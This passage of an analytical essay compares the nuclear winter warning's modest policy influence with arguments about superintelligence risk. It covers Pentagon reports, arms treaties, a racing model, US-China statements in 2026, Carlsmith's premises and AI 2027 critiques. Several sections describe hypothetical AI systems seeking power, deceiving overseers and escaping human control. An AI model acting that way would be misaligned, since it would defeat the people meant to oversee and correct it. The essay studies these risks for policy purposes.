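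Scientists may also have helped save the first big treaty. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and came close to agreeing on enormous cuts, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted limits on testing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in space and Reagan refused. Velikhov and the physicist Roald Sagdeev argued that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI cheaply. In February 1987 Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident who had just returned from seven years of internal exile, publicly called it "a Maginot Line in space". Gorbachev then separated the talks on intermediate-range missiles from the dispute over SDI, and the two leaders signed a treaty on those missiles that December. The scientists' advice probably made this concession easier, but it was about missile defence, not nuclear winter.

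### The Pentagon's answer in 1985

*The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985) is the clearest record of what the American government decided to do about nuclear winter. Congress had required the Defense Department to report on what the theory meant for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence, and on how the department would act on the answers. Weinberger, the defence secretary, submitted the report in March 1985.

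Weinberger accepted the mechanism, writing that there was "fairly general agreement" on how smoke and dust could spread and cool the ground, but he said nobody could predict the size of the effect. His department considered it equally possible that a war would have no long-term effect on the climate or that it would bring months of freezing weather. NBC announced on the evening news that the Pentagon had accepted the theory as valid.

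Weinberger did not accept that the theory required a new policy. He wrote that deterrence, arms control and SDI all remained "fundamentally sound". The government had proposed limiting each side to 5,000 warheads on ballistic missiles, a cut of about a third, but Weinberger doubted that any cuts achievable in the near term would do much to reduce the consequences of a large war. Sagan's own threshold supports him, because the two sides would still have had 10,000 of these warheads between them, five times the most that Sagan thought the climate could withstand.

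Sagan had concluded that nuclear arsenals needed much deeper cuts. Weinberger used nuclear winter to argue for SDI instead. He wrote that even a single layer of defence might limit the damage to the climate more than any reduction the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. Sagan had already pointed out that thousands of warheads could get through such a shield. Both men agreed that modest cuts would not remove the danger, but they drew opposite policy conclusions, each in favour of what he had already supported.

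The theory did not change targeting either. Weinberger said that the United States already refused to target civilian populations, and that more accurate missiles had allowed it to use smaller warheads. Over about twenty years, the number of American weapons had fallen by about 30% and their total explosive power by roughly three quarters. Both trends would tend to reduce the smoke from a war. But Weinberger acknowledged that the policies behind them began before anyone was studying the effects on the climate, so they were not a response to the warning. He left open the possibility of adding new targeting options once the science improved. The agency responsible for civil defence thought it impractical to change its plans before then.

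Outside consultants confirmed the point about targeting later that year. The Palomar Corporation had spent a year studying nuclear winter for the Defense Nuclear Agency, and the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* revealed its findings. The consultants wrote that American planners "do not consider" how much smoke and dust a given target would produce.

The consultants also saw that fear of nuclear winter could have unwelcome effects. Attacking an enemy's leaders and command centres takes far fewer warheads than attacking its missile silos, and so makes less smoke. A country that feared nuclear winter might therefore find an attack on leaders and command centres more attractive. It might also hesitate to attack at all, and Robock and Toon credit this self-deterrence with helping to prevent nuclear war since the 1980s. Weinberger refused to rely on self-deterrence,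 because he could not be sure that Soviet leaders expected every possible attack to damage the climate. The absence of nuclear war since 1983 can't show whether fear of nuclear winter helped prevent one, since there was none in the previous 38 years either.

The warning demonstrably led the US government to do more research. The Defense Department's spending on the subject rose from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986, and the Energy Department spent about $2 million a year. Congress passed a law requiring talks with the Soviet Union about joint studies, according to Scouras and colleagues. In March 1986 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, published a report on the uncertainties. Two years later an interagency study projected "severe disruption" of the food supply after a nuclear war. Officials took the danger seriously enough to keep studying it,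 but they did not change the war plans.

### Other explanations for the cuts

Some of the most important steps towards arms reduction came before anyone had heard of nuclear winter.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantles its own |
| May 1982 | Reagan calls for cutting strategic arsenals by at least a third, and talks begin |
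| June 1982 | About a million people gather in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces SDI |
| October to December 1983 | Sagan and his colleagues publish nuclear winter |
| August 1985 | Gorbachev stops Soviet nuclear tests |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev proposes abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| April 1986 | The Chernobyl reactor explodes |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
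| July 1991 | Bush and Gorbachev sign the first treaty to cut strategic warheads |

The 1987 treaty grew out of an offer Reagan made in 1981, and the 1991 treaty grew out of talks that began in 1982, so nuclear winter cannot have inspired either proposal. After 1985, the Soviet Union had a leader, Gorbachev, who was willing to accept them. The case for the theory's influence therefore depends mostly on whether it influenced him.

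Von Hippel gives Gorbachev much of the credit, along with the protesters in Europe and America and Reagan's response to them. The protests arose from fear of new missiles and from the Reagan administration's talk of fighting a nuclear war. Nuclear winter may have given the existing movement a new argument. In March 1985, for instance, Representative Timothy Wirth said the theory meant the country should "build less". Some of the theory's influence may have come through the public, but the freeze movement was already enormous in 1982, so it is hard to say how much the theory added.

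Soviet economic trouble is another possible explanation. In 2015 Gorbachev conceded that the cost of the arms race "did indeed play a role", but insisted that it was not decisive. He had given the economy more weight in 1987, when he told the Moscow forum that domestic policy determined Soviet foreign policy "more than ever before" and that he wanted to spend the country's resources on reform. Economic trouble gave him good reason to stop competing with the United States, but it less obviously explains why he also wanted to abolish every nuclear weapon.

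Some people in the West argue that Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to give in. The political scientist Janice Stein raised this view with Gorbachev in Peace Magazine's *Our common home* and told him she thought it was wrong.

Gorbachev cited Chernobyl more often than any other example, but the accident came too late to explain his first moves. By the time it happened in April 1986, he had already stopped nuclear tests and proposed complete disarmament. It could have made him more determined at Reykjavik and afterwards. Nuclear winter fits the timing better, because scientists in Moscow were working on it before he took power. He called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons in his first speech as leader, and the theory could have helped form the outlook he brought to office.

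If nuclear winter had shaped the treaties, their terms would probably reflect it. The 1991 treaty allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads, for a total six times Sagan's upper limit of 2,000. New START, the last of the series, left about 1,700 deployed on each side, which is also above his limit. The 1987 treaty eliminated about 2,700 missiles but did not require either side to destroy the warheads, because officials thought that checking would be too intrusive. Negotiators seldom get everything their leaders want, so the terms are better evidence of how the bargaining went than of anyone's motives, but nobody seems to have bargained over the climate.

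### How much credit nuclear winter deserves

Historians who have studied the episode make modest claims about its influence. Drawing on work by Lawrence Badash, Paul Rubinson and Matthias Dörries, Lepore concludes that nuclear winter "did not end the Cold War" but did weaken the logic of deterrence. Rubinson says the congressional hearings of 1984 "essentially put deterrence on trial". But the Pentagon reaffirmed deterrence the following March, and the United States and Russia still depend on it.

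Scouras and colleagues are more sceptical. They found "no definitive evidence" that the theory had a significant effect on the arms reductions of the late 1980s, and they call it "particularly speculative" to say the theory was a major cause of the Cold War's end. They draw on Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* for the political argument in Washington, where some people dismissed the theory as one more horror on a long list. They also cite Rubinson's evidence that each government used the theory to defend its own position. Most of the scientific studies, policy papers and government reports they reviewed were American, so their review is a better guide to the theory's influence on the American government than on the Soviet one.

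The evidence indicates that both leaders knew about nuclear winter, that it gave campaigners and members of Congress a new argument, and that it probably added to Gorbachev's fear of nuclear war. It does not support Conn's claim that nuclear winter was a driving force. Without the theory, Reagan's 1981 offer would still have stood, and Gorbachev would still have had an expensive arms race to escape and, from 1986, the example of Chernobyl. The 1987 treaty would probably have happened anyway, though it is much harder to imagine without Gorbachev.

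Soviet documents could change this judgement. Gorbachev told Mohr and Schepp that a committee of officials and experts, known as the Five, prepared arms control proposals before the Politburo decided on them. A paper in which the Five recommended cuts because of the climate research would be far stronger evidence than anything Gorbachev said in 2000.

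## Would warnings about AI work in the same way?

The nuclear winter scientists expected leaders to hold back from a nuclear attack out of self-interest, once they understood that it could ruin their own country. AI risk advocates make a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that anyone who builds it without being able to control it will lose along with everyone else. The nuclear winter warning had only a modest influence on policy in the 1980s, and several features of AI could make an appeal to self-interest even weaker.

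### How the Future of Life Institute uses the history

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, has done more than any other AI campaign group to celebrate the theory of nuclear winter. It published Conn's claim that fear of nuclear winter was a driving force behind arms reductions. In August 2022 it gave its annual award to eight people for discovering and popularising the theory. They were Jeannie Peterson, the Ambio editor who had commissioned the first research, and seven scientists, including Sagan, Turco, Toon, Robock and Stenchikov.

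In its announcement *Future Of Life Award 2022* (2022), the Future of Life Institute states that Reagan and Gorbachev both credited nuclear winter with helping to end the arms race. That is more than the record supports, at least for Reagan. Tegmark also said that leaders who understood nuclear winter better would be less likely to cause one through recklessness.

Tegmark was talking about nuclear war, and the institute's account of the award-winning work does not mention AI. The listed topics of two podcast episodes, *Brian Toon on Nuclear Winter, Asteroids, Volcanoes, and the Future of Humanity* and *Alan Robock on Nuclear Winter, Famine, and Geoengineering*, do not include AI either. Conn did write about AI in the same 2016 article, but in separate news items unconnected with nuclear winter.

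The link between the nuclear winter and AI arguments is therefore only implied, although the two have the same form. According to TIME, the institute groups nuclear war with superintelligent AI among "extreme large-scale risks". Tegmark (2023) called for a pause in developing larger AI models and described the race between nations as a suicide race that only the superintelligence would win. Sagan had used the word "suicide" for a nuclear first strike.

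Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack explicitly compare AI with nuclear winter, but they would probably dislike this use of the analogy. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they warned that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race.

### Self-deterrence and its conditions

Before 1983, the main reason not to launch a surprise nuclear attack was that the victim might hit back. Sagan added a second reason. He estimated that destroying the other side's silos, bomber bases and command posts would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads, which was above his threshold for a climatic catastrophe. After about ten days, the wind might carry the cold and darkness to the attacker's own country. Sagan called such an attack "tantamount to national suicide", even if nobody retaliated. He made the same point in a lecture at Harvard's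 Kennedy School, which The Harvard Crimson quoted.

In *Self-assured destruction*, Robock and Toon (2012) argued that this was still true of the smaller arsenals that the New START treaty allowed. The title plays on "mutual assured destruction" (MAD), the older idea that each side holds back because the other could destroy it in return.

Self-deterrence works only on leaders who know about the danger and believe in it. Sagan compared it to a Doomsday Machine, which is useless if the enemy has never heard of it. He assumed that policymakers would soon learn about nuclear winter, but many strategists kept ignoring it. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *International Security* that an American surprise attack on Russia's or China's long-range missiles would have a reasonable chance of success. Toon objected that nobody could call the result a success after considering the effects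 on the climate (University of Colorado, 2009). Robock and Toon complained in 2012 that military planners treated climate effects as collateral damage. Robock, Xia and their co-authors were still making much the same complaint in *Physics Today* in 2026, according to Zhao (2026), in *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War*.

Leaders who believe a warning may still look for a way round it. Sagan predicted that his results would lead to calls for small burrowing warheads, which start few fires. He thought these would make a first strike more tempting. Rueter and Kalil, in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found that hawks did use the theory to argue for limited strikes, missile defence and weapons that would do less environmental damage. An AI developer who accepts the danger can reason similarly and decide to build a safe superintelligence before a careless rival builds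 an unsafe one.

The two warnings also differ in what people would have to give up to heed them. Nuclear weapons would cause a nuclear winter only if they were used on a large scale, so a government can believe in the theory and still keep thousands of warheads. If AI risk advocates are right, a superintelligence could be dangerous as soon as someone builds and runs it. Self-deterrence would then have to stop governments and companies from building the technology at all, whereas the theory of nuclear winter never stopped governments from building nuclear weapons.

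### When the risk of shared ruin deters

A simple calculation shows when fear of its own ruin should stop a country from building a superintelligence. The numbers are invented for illustration and come from no published estimate. Suppose that no rival is close to building one. The country gains *G* if it stays in control and loses *L* if it does not, and the chance of losing control is *p*:

*value of building = (1 − p)G − pL*

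Not building is worth zero, so the country should hold back when

*p > G / (G + L)*

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 90, the threshold is 10%. At a risk of 5%, building has an expected value of +5. At 20%, the expected value is −10, so the country should hold back even if it cares only about itself.

Now suppose that a rival will build a superintelligence anyway, and that the risk of losing control is 20% whether or not the first country joins in. If the first country joins, it has an even chance of finishing first and collecting the gain. The country that finishes second gains nothing, and a loss of control ruins both.

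| What happens | Value to the first country |
|---|---|
| Neither country builds | 0 |
| Only the first country builds | −10 |
| Both countries race | −14 |
| Only the rival builds | −18 |

Racing is now better than staying out, because −14 is better than −18. The expected loss from catastrophe, *pL*, is the same either way, so the only difference is the chance of winning, which makes racing better by (1 − *p*)*G*/2. This is positive for any risk below 100%, so a higher estimate of *p* would not change the decision unless it reached 100%.

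The table also shows that if the rival holds back, the first country does best by holding back too, since 0 is better than −10. At a risk below 10%, it would want to build even if it trusted its rival completely. A believable warning can therefore make two countries that are determined to build willing to stop, but only if each is sure the other will, and the warning cannot provide that assurance.

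The result changes again if joining the race increases the danger, for example because both sides skip safety tests to save time. In this example, staying out becomes the better choice if joining would raise the risk from 20% to more than about 24%. If the country also counted finishing second as a loss of 10, because it feared domination by the winner, that threshold would rise to about 29%. Leaders therefore have to judge how much danger their joining adds and how bad it would be to lose. The added danger is easier to judge in a nuclear war, where every city that a country sets on fire adds smoke.

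An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the United States and China are already in this position. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of losing to the other. The article argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence breaks down here because whoever gets the technology first could keep an almost permanent advantage. That is a big assumption, since leads in AI have often lasted only a few months. If this one were as short, finishing second would do a country much less harm, and it could wait more safely.

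### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Countries can stop each other from building without agreeing on the exact risk, but their estimates have to fall on the same side of the threshold. In the example, a country that puts the risk at 5% will build even if a rival puts it at 20%. In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists could at least run similar climate models and compare the results. With AI, McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that some experts see little hard evidence of any existential risk. Estimating *p* for AI is a separate and harder problem.

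AI also offers benefits that a nuclear attack does not. McNamara expects it to improve medical treatment and green technology, and hopes that poorer countries will share in the gains because much AI technology is easy to copy. If these benefits raised *G* from 10 to 30, the threshold in the example would rise from 10% to 25%. Much of the benefit would come from systems that are not dangerous, and developers may not know which improvement will make a system dangerous. An agreement that banned only superintelligence would keep most of the benefits, but governments would have to agree on what counts as superintelligence.

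Most AI developers, unlike those of nuclear weapons, are private companies, and McNamara observes that the American military now depends heavily on civilian innovation. The profits from AI go mainly to the companies, whereas a loss of control would harm everyone. Executives would also die if humanity went extinct, so self-interest still gives them some reason for caution. But someone who counted only 15 of the 90 units of harm would accept a risk of up to 40%. Governments could correct this by regulating the companies, although McNamara thinks the US government will find it hard to resist the military advantages of leading in AI.

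The number of developers matters too. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the warheads, so two governments could have removed most of the danger. China alone has almost 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Few of their makers could build anything close to a superintelligence, but the number who can may grow. If each capable developer independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would do so is 81% with two developers and only 35% with ten. A law that bound all ten would improve the odds considerably.

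In 1983 Sagan described a problem that would also arise in checking an AI agreement. He was discussing a proposed treaty against aiming missiles at cities. Inspectors could visit a silo and read the target coordinates, but the crew could change them back an hour later. He wondered how people who doubted that satellites could count missiles ten metres long would trust a treaty about "what is encoded in a microchip one millimeter long".

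An agreement to limit AI would have the same weakness, since inspectors would need to know what a company was training as well as what equipment it owned. The equipment is easier to check. McNamara suggests that governments could track the chips used to train AI models, much as they track uranium and plutonium. Tracking chips could limit the size of a training run without anyone reading the software, just as arms treaties limited the number of missiles without controlling where they were aimed. It would work less well if developers learned to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

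### What arms control can teach

Advocates of an international agreement on AI usually look to nuclear treaties rather than nuclear winter. Connor Leahy runs Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and advises the campaign group ControlAI. In his 2025 newspaper column *Draw a red line against AI in nuclear war*, he argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 shows that countries can agree on how to manage dangers of this size. Under the treaty, nuclear powers help other countries develop civilian nuclear energy, and inspectors check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

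Leahy counts 13 countries that had nuclear weapons around 1960, or were pursuing or considering them, and 11 today. Within those totals, the number that have the bomb has risen from four to nine. The treaty probably did prevent a much larger increase, but a similar result for AI would be little comfort if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. The treaty also took about 25 years from the first bombs to come into force, as McNamara notes, and there may not be that much time with AI.

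ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) draws lessons from one failed and one partly successful attempt at nuclear arms control. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control and removed the Security Council veto on nuclear matters, but the Soviet Union rejected it. ControlAI concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when everyone would benefit. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969, required less of each side. Each could check on the other from a distance, with little need for inspectors on the ground, and the agreements slowed the arms race without ending it. ControlAI suggests that shared technical standards and outside audits could build trust over AI in the same gradual way.

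McNamara proposes a different way to begin, which Cold War theorists called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One power makes a voluntary concession and keeps pressing the others to match it. He thinks the European Union is most likely to try this with AI because it is behind in the race and would gain from a slower one. For the same reason, its restraint would do little to reassure Washington or Beijing. Gorbachev gave up much more when he halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, and Reagan did not match him.

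These lessons come from treaties between rivals who feared each other's weapons. Loss of control would be more like an accident, which nobody wants. This makes some cooperation easier, because each country benefits if its rival's systems stay under control. Thorbecke, for example, wants a slower race, as well as direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers can share safety information. Sharing a safety method need not slow anyone down, so governments could agree to it while still competing. But the method might give a developer the confidence to build more powerful systems sooner.

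### What governments accepted in 2026

The US and Chinese governments both spoke about losing control of AI in 2026, but neither concluded that it should stop building AI. In July President Xi Jinping compared AI to a thousand-li horse, a legendary animal that can run hundreds of kilometres in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that without reins the horse could escape its rider. By September Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers were warning about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

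Xi met President Trump at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions. They still agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, and the White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the two countries shared the risk but would continue to compete.

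The strongest official warning came from Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, on 16 November. 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally, that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Qiushi repeated the passage on its website eleven days later, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

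*Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

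The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan calls for firm safety limits and permanent human control, but also for room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan makes part of the argument for self-deterrence, writing that these dangers cross borders and that no country can manage them alone, but does not conclude that China should hold back.

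Soviet officials also promoted the theory of nuclear winter without giving up their weapons, but they did so mainly abroad and limited discussion at home. Qiushi is a journal for Party members, so someone in the Party evidently wanted Chinese officials to read its warning, which makes it harder to dismiss as propaganda for foreigners.

Three days after the essay appeared, Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one detail, saying that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent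 says*, 2026). Human involvement could reduce the chance that a machine starts a war, but it would not stop a company from losing control of a system in its own data centre.

In an essay, Qing Yuan blames rivalry and export controls for blocking work on military AI and joint risk assessments, and suggests building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief, public health and climate warnings. Such cooperation might eventually help two governments believe each other's promises about superintelligence, but it would not yet let either check whether the other had stopped building it.

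## How climate models differ from arguments about AI risk

Whether self-interest should stop anyone from building a superintelligence depends on the chance of losing control of it, which there is no agreed way to calculate. Nuclear winter researchers at least have climate models. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who warn about AI risk to produce a model of their own.

### Cowen's challenge and the replies

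Tyler Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023 that he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how AI would end the world, and that 20 years of serious discussion had not produced one. He thought epidemics and climate change were different because people could look at those models, object to their assumptions and compare them with data. His remarks appear in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

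According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), Cowen also thinks that the people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a danger that is far from certain.

A month earlier, Cowen had made the same demand of Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had argued that natural selection would probably favour AI systems over people, and he put the probability of doom above 80%. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen suggested that a model should account for people choosing which AI systems to use and recommend, so that for a while at least the systems that please them will spread. He suggested it should also include people's ability to set terms for an AI system, much as an employer does for staff. He did not claim that either factor would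 keep AI safe. He wanted to know how well validated a model had to be before Hendrycks felt justified in announcing such a figure.

Cowen did not mention nuclear winter, which would have been an awkward example for him. It has a mathematical model, and researchers can test parts of that model against data, but only a nuclear war could test the whole forecast.

Some people thought his request was a mistake. One commenter on the forum post called mathematical modelling at this stage a "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knows which technical paths AI will take or what a general AI would want. Others gave an example from evolution. Ten million years ago, no trend line would have shown that the descendants of apes might one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. Apes and sloths lived on different continents, and a sloth would have won a fight. A forecaster would have had to guess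 that the apes' descendants would invent weapons, because a mathematical model can't include an invention that nobody has made yet.

The sloth story explains why a model might be missing even if the danger is real. It is not evidence that the danger is real, since someone could tell the same story about any new species, and most new species never threatened sloths. The story also goes too far if it implies that mathematics is useless wherever somebody is planning, because economists often model rivals who think ahead. But economists usually specify the available moves in advance, and much of the worry about superintelligence concerns moves that nobody has thought of.

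Other people replied that models did exist. One had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems get better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. Its maker said Cowen thought it was cool but not actual evidence. Another commenter pointed to a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, but doubted Cowen would like it.

### What a climate model contains and leaves out

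A climate model divides the air and oceans into a grid and calculates how energy, air and water move from each cell to its neighbours. The equations come from physics that scientists had tested long before anyone thought of nuclear winter, and weather forecasters check closely related ones every day. To study nuclear winter, researchers add soot to some cells and run the model forward, though they are much less sure how much soot to add than they are of the physics.

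Climate models keep the physics separate from the inputs, so people can usually find out why two forecasts disagree. Much of the dispute between Los Alamos and the Rutgers group, for example, was about the fuel in cities, which researchers could survey. Someone who distrusts the figure of 150 Tg of soot can run the same model with 15 Tg and compare the results.

The climate calculation starts after the war has begun, so it also leaves out the hardest question, which is how likely the war is. In 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked whether any nuclear war is too small to cause a nuclear winter, given the risk of escalation and the uncertainty of human behaviour. Climate models can't be used to answer that question. Cowen asked AI risk advocates for a model of the entire process by which the world would end, and nuclear winter researchers don't have one either.

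### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, did try to cover the entire process. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

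| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
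| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith chose every probability by judgement. For the first premise, he drew on studies of AI progress and on expert opinion, but he had no measurement that favoured 65% over 50%. For the others, he relied mainly on argument. He put the third premise below 50% partly because he expected developers to find many of the problems in testing, and to fear lawsuits, regulation and harm to themselves. He put the fifth at 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

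Small changes multiply, as in the soot calculation. Adding ten percentage points to each premise's probability, with the last capped at 100%, gives a total of about 13%. Subtracting ten points from each gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's low and high estimates were about 1% and about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. His note on the change gave a new overall estimate but no new figures for the six premises, so readers could not tell which he had reconsidered. By contrast, when Thompson and Schneider reduced the predicted cooling in 1986, readers could see that the difference came from adding oceans and winds to the model.

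Carlsmith also discussed how his method might give misleading results. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, but he had deliberately made the two versions consistent, so this was not an independent check. The total could also be too low because a catastrophe might happen without satisfying all six premises, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with already found it alarming.

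Leaving out the first two premises makes the comparison with nuclear winter fairer, because climate modellers also assume that the trigger, a nuclear war, has happened. The probabilities of the remaining four premises multiply to about 10%, which was Carlsmith's original estimate of the chance of catastrophe if people can build these systems and have strong reasons to do so. This conditional prediction still depends entirely on judgement. Climate researchers also have to guess how much soot a burning apartment block produces, but somebody could measure it. No similar measurement would show whether 40% or 70% is the right probability for the third premise, at least until the systems exist.

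### Combining the opinions of experts

In 2023, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turned a modified version of Carlsmith's argument into interactive software. Users set the probabilities with sliders and can compare their result with the answers of researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. They can also decide how much weight to give broader arguments, such as comparisons with earlier technologies.

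The team hoped that a shared model would help opponents find the exact point on which they disagreed. It had seen this work in a dispute over old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After decades of deadlock between oil companies, fishermen and environmental groups, a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. The precedent is hopeful, but people arguing about superintelligence can't yet study one the way those organisations could study the platforms, the fish and the cost of removal.

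The median of the reviewers' answers implied a 9.15% chance of catastrophe. The team also fitted a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers, which implied that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17% and about 5% above 27%. The software therefore shows fairly well what these experts believed, but it contains no new evidence about whether they were right. A few reviewers did not accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question and left some answers blank.

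The team remarks that one AI expert may put a risk at 15% and another at 80%, while two meteorologists rarely differ that much about the chance of rain. Meteorologists find out the next day whether it rained, and they can correct their habits thousands of times over a career. When climate models disagree, researchers can run them on identical inputs and look for the part that causes the difference.

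The choice of steps also caused problems at a workshop described in a comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Participants tried to fit different stories of an AI takeover into the model, and found that the step involving $1 trillion of damage didn't fit naturally into several of them. An AI system could gain power through manipulation and economic pressure, or people could legally hand it power, without any visible disaster.

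### *AI 2027* and its critics

*AI 2027*, a much better-known forecast, does start from measurements. Published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it is a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and whether it then kills everyone depends on government policy. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. One of the supporting documents forecasts when companies will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

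METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, made the measurements by timing people on a set of tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI. A system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. By early 2025 the longest 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or every three and a half months in the most recent period.

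To get a date from this, the forecasters had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and a colleague chose a month and a half. They also had to decide how fast the horizon would grow. Each gave a probability of roughly 40% to a curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for *n* doublings is

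*months = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)*

The total time never exceeds 45 months, however large the number of doublings, *n*, becomes. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, it takes about 10 doublings to reach a month and a half of full-time work and about 16 to reach ten years. On the accelerating curve, the first target takes 29 months and the second takes 37, so an eightyfold difference in the target changes the date by only eight months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the two dates would be 27 months apart.

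titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected strongly to this curve. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, pointed out that it reaches infinity on a fixed date wherever it starts. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, when a slightly different figure would have changed the result a great deal.

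Other assumptions did not fit the past. The model assumed that research would speed up as AI took over more of the work. This implied, by titotal's calculation, that progress was already about two thirds faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated a gain of 3 to 30%. The write-up of the team's preferred method described a curve fitted to scores on a test of research engineering, but the code instead relied on dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

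METR had only 11 data points. To show how little these points constrain the trend, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting them, but did not endorse any.

| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* accelerating curve, with faster research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
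| The pace of 2024 and 2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The average pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

Lifland and Kokotajlo, replying for the forecasters, accepted several of these points and awarded titotal $500. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model properly, and they withdrew one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. But they still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They argued that nobody could yet check every important factor against data, and that guessing a factor carefully was better than leaving it out. They considered their forecast the best available and invited others to improve on it. Lifland had already revised the model, and his new medians were 2029 and 2030.

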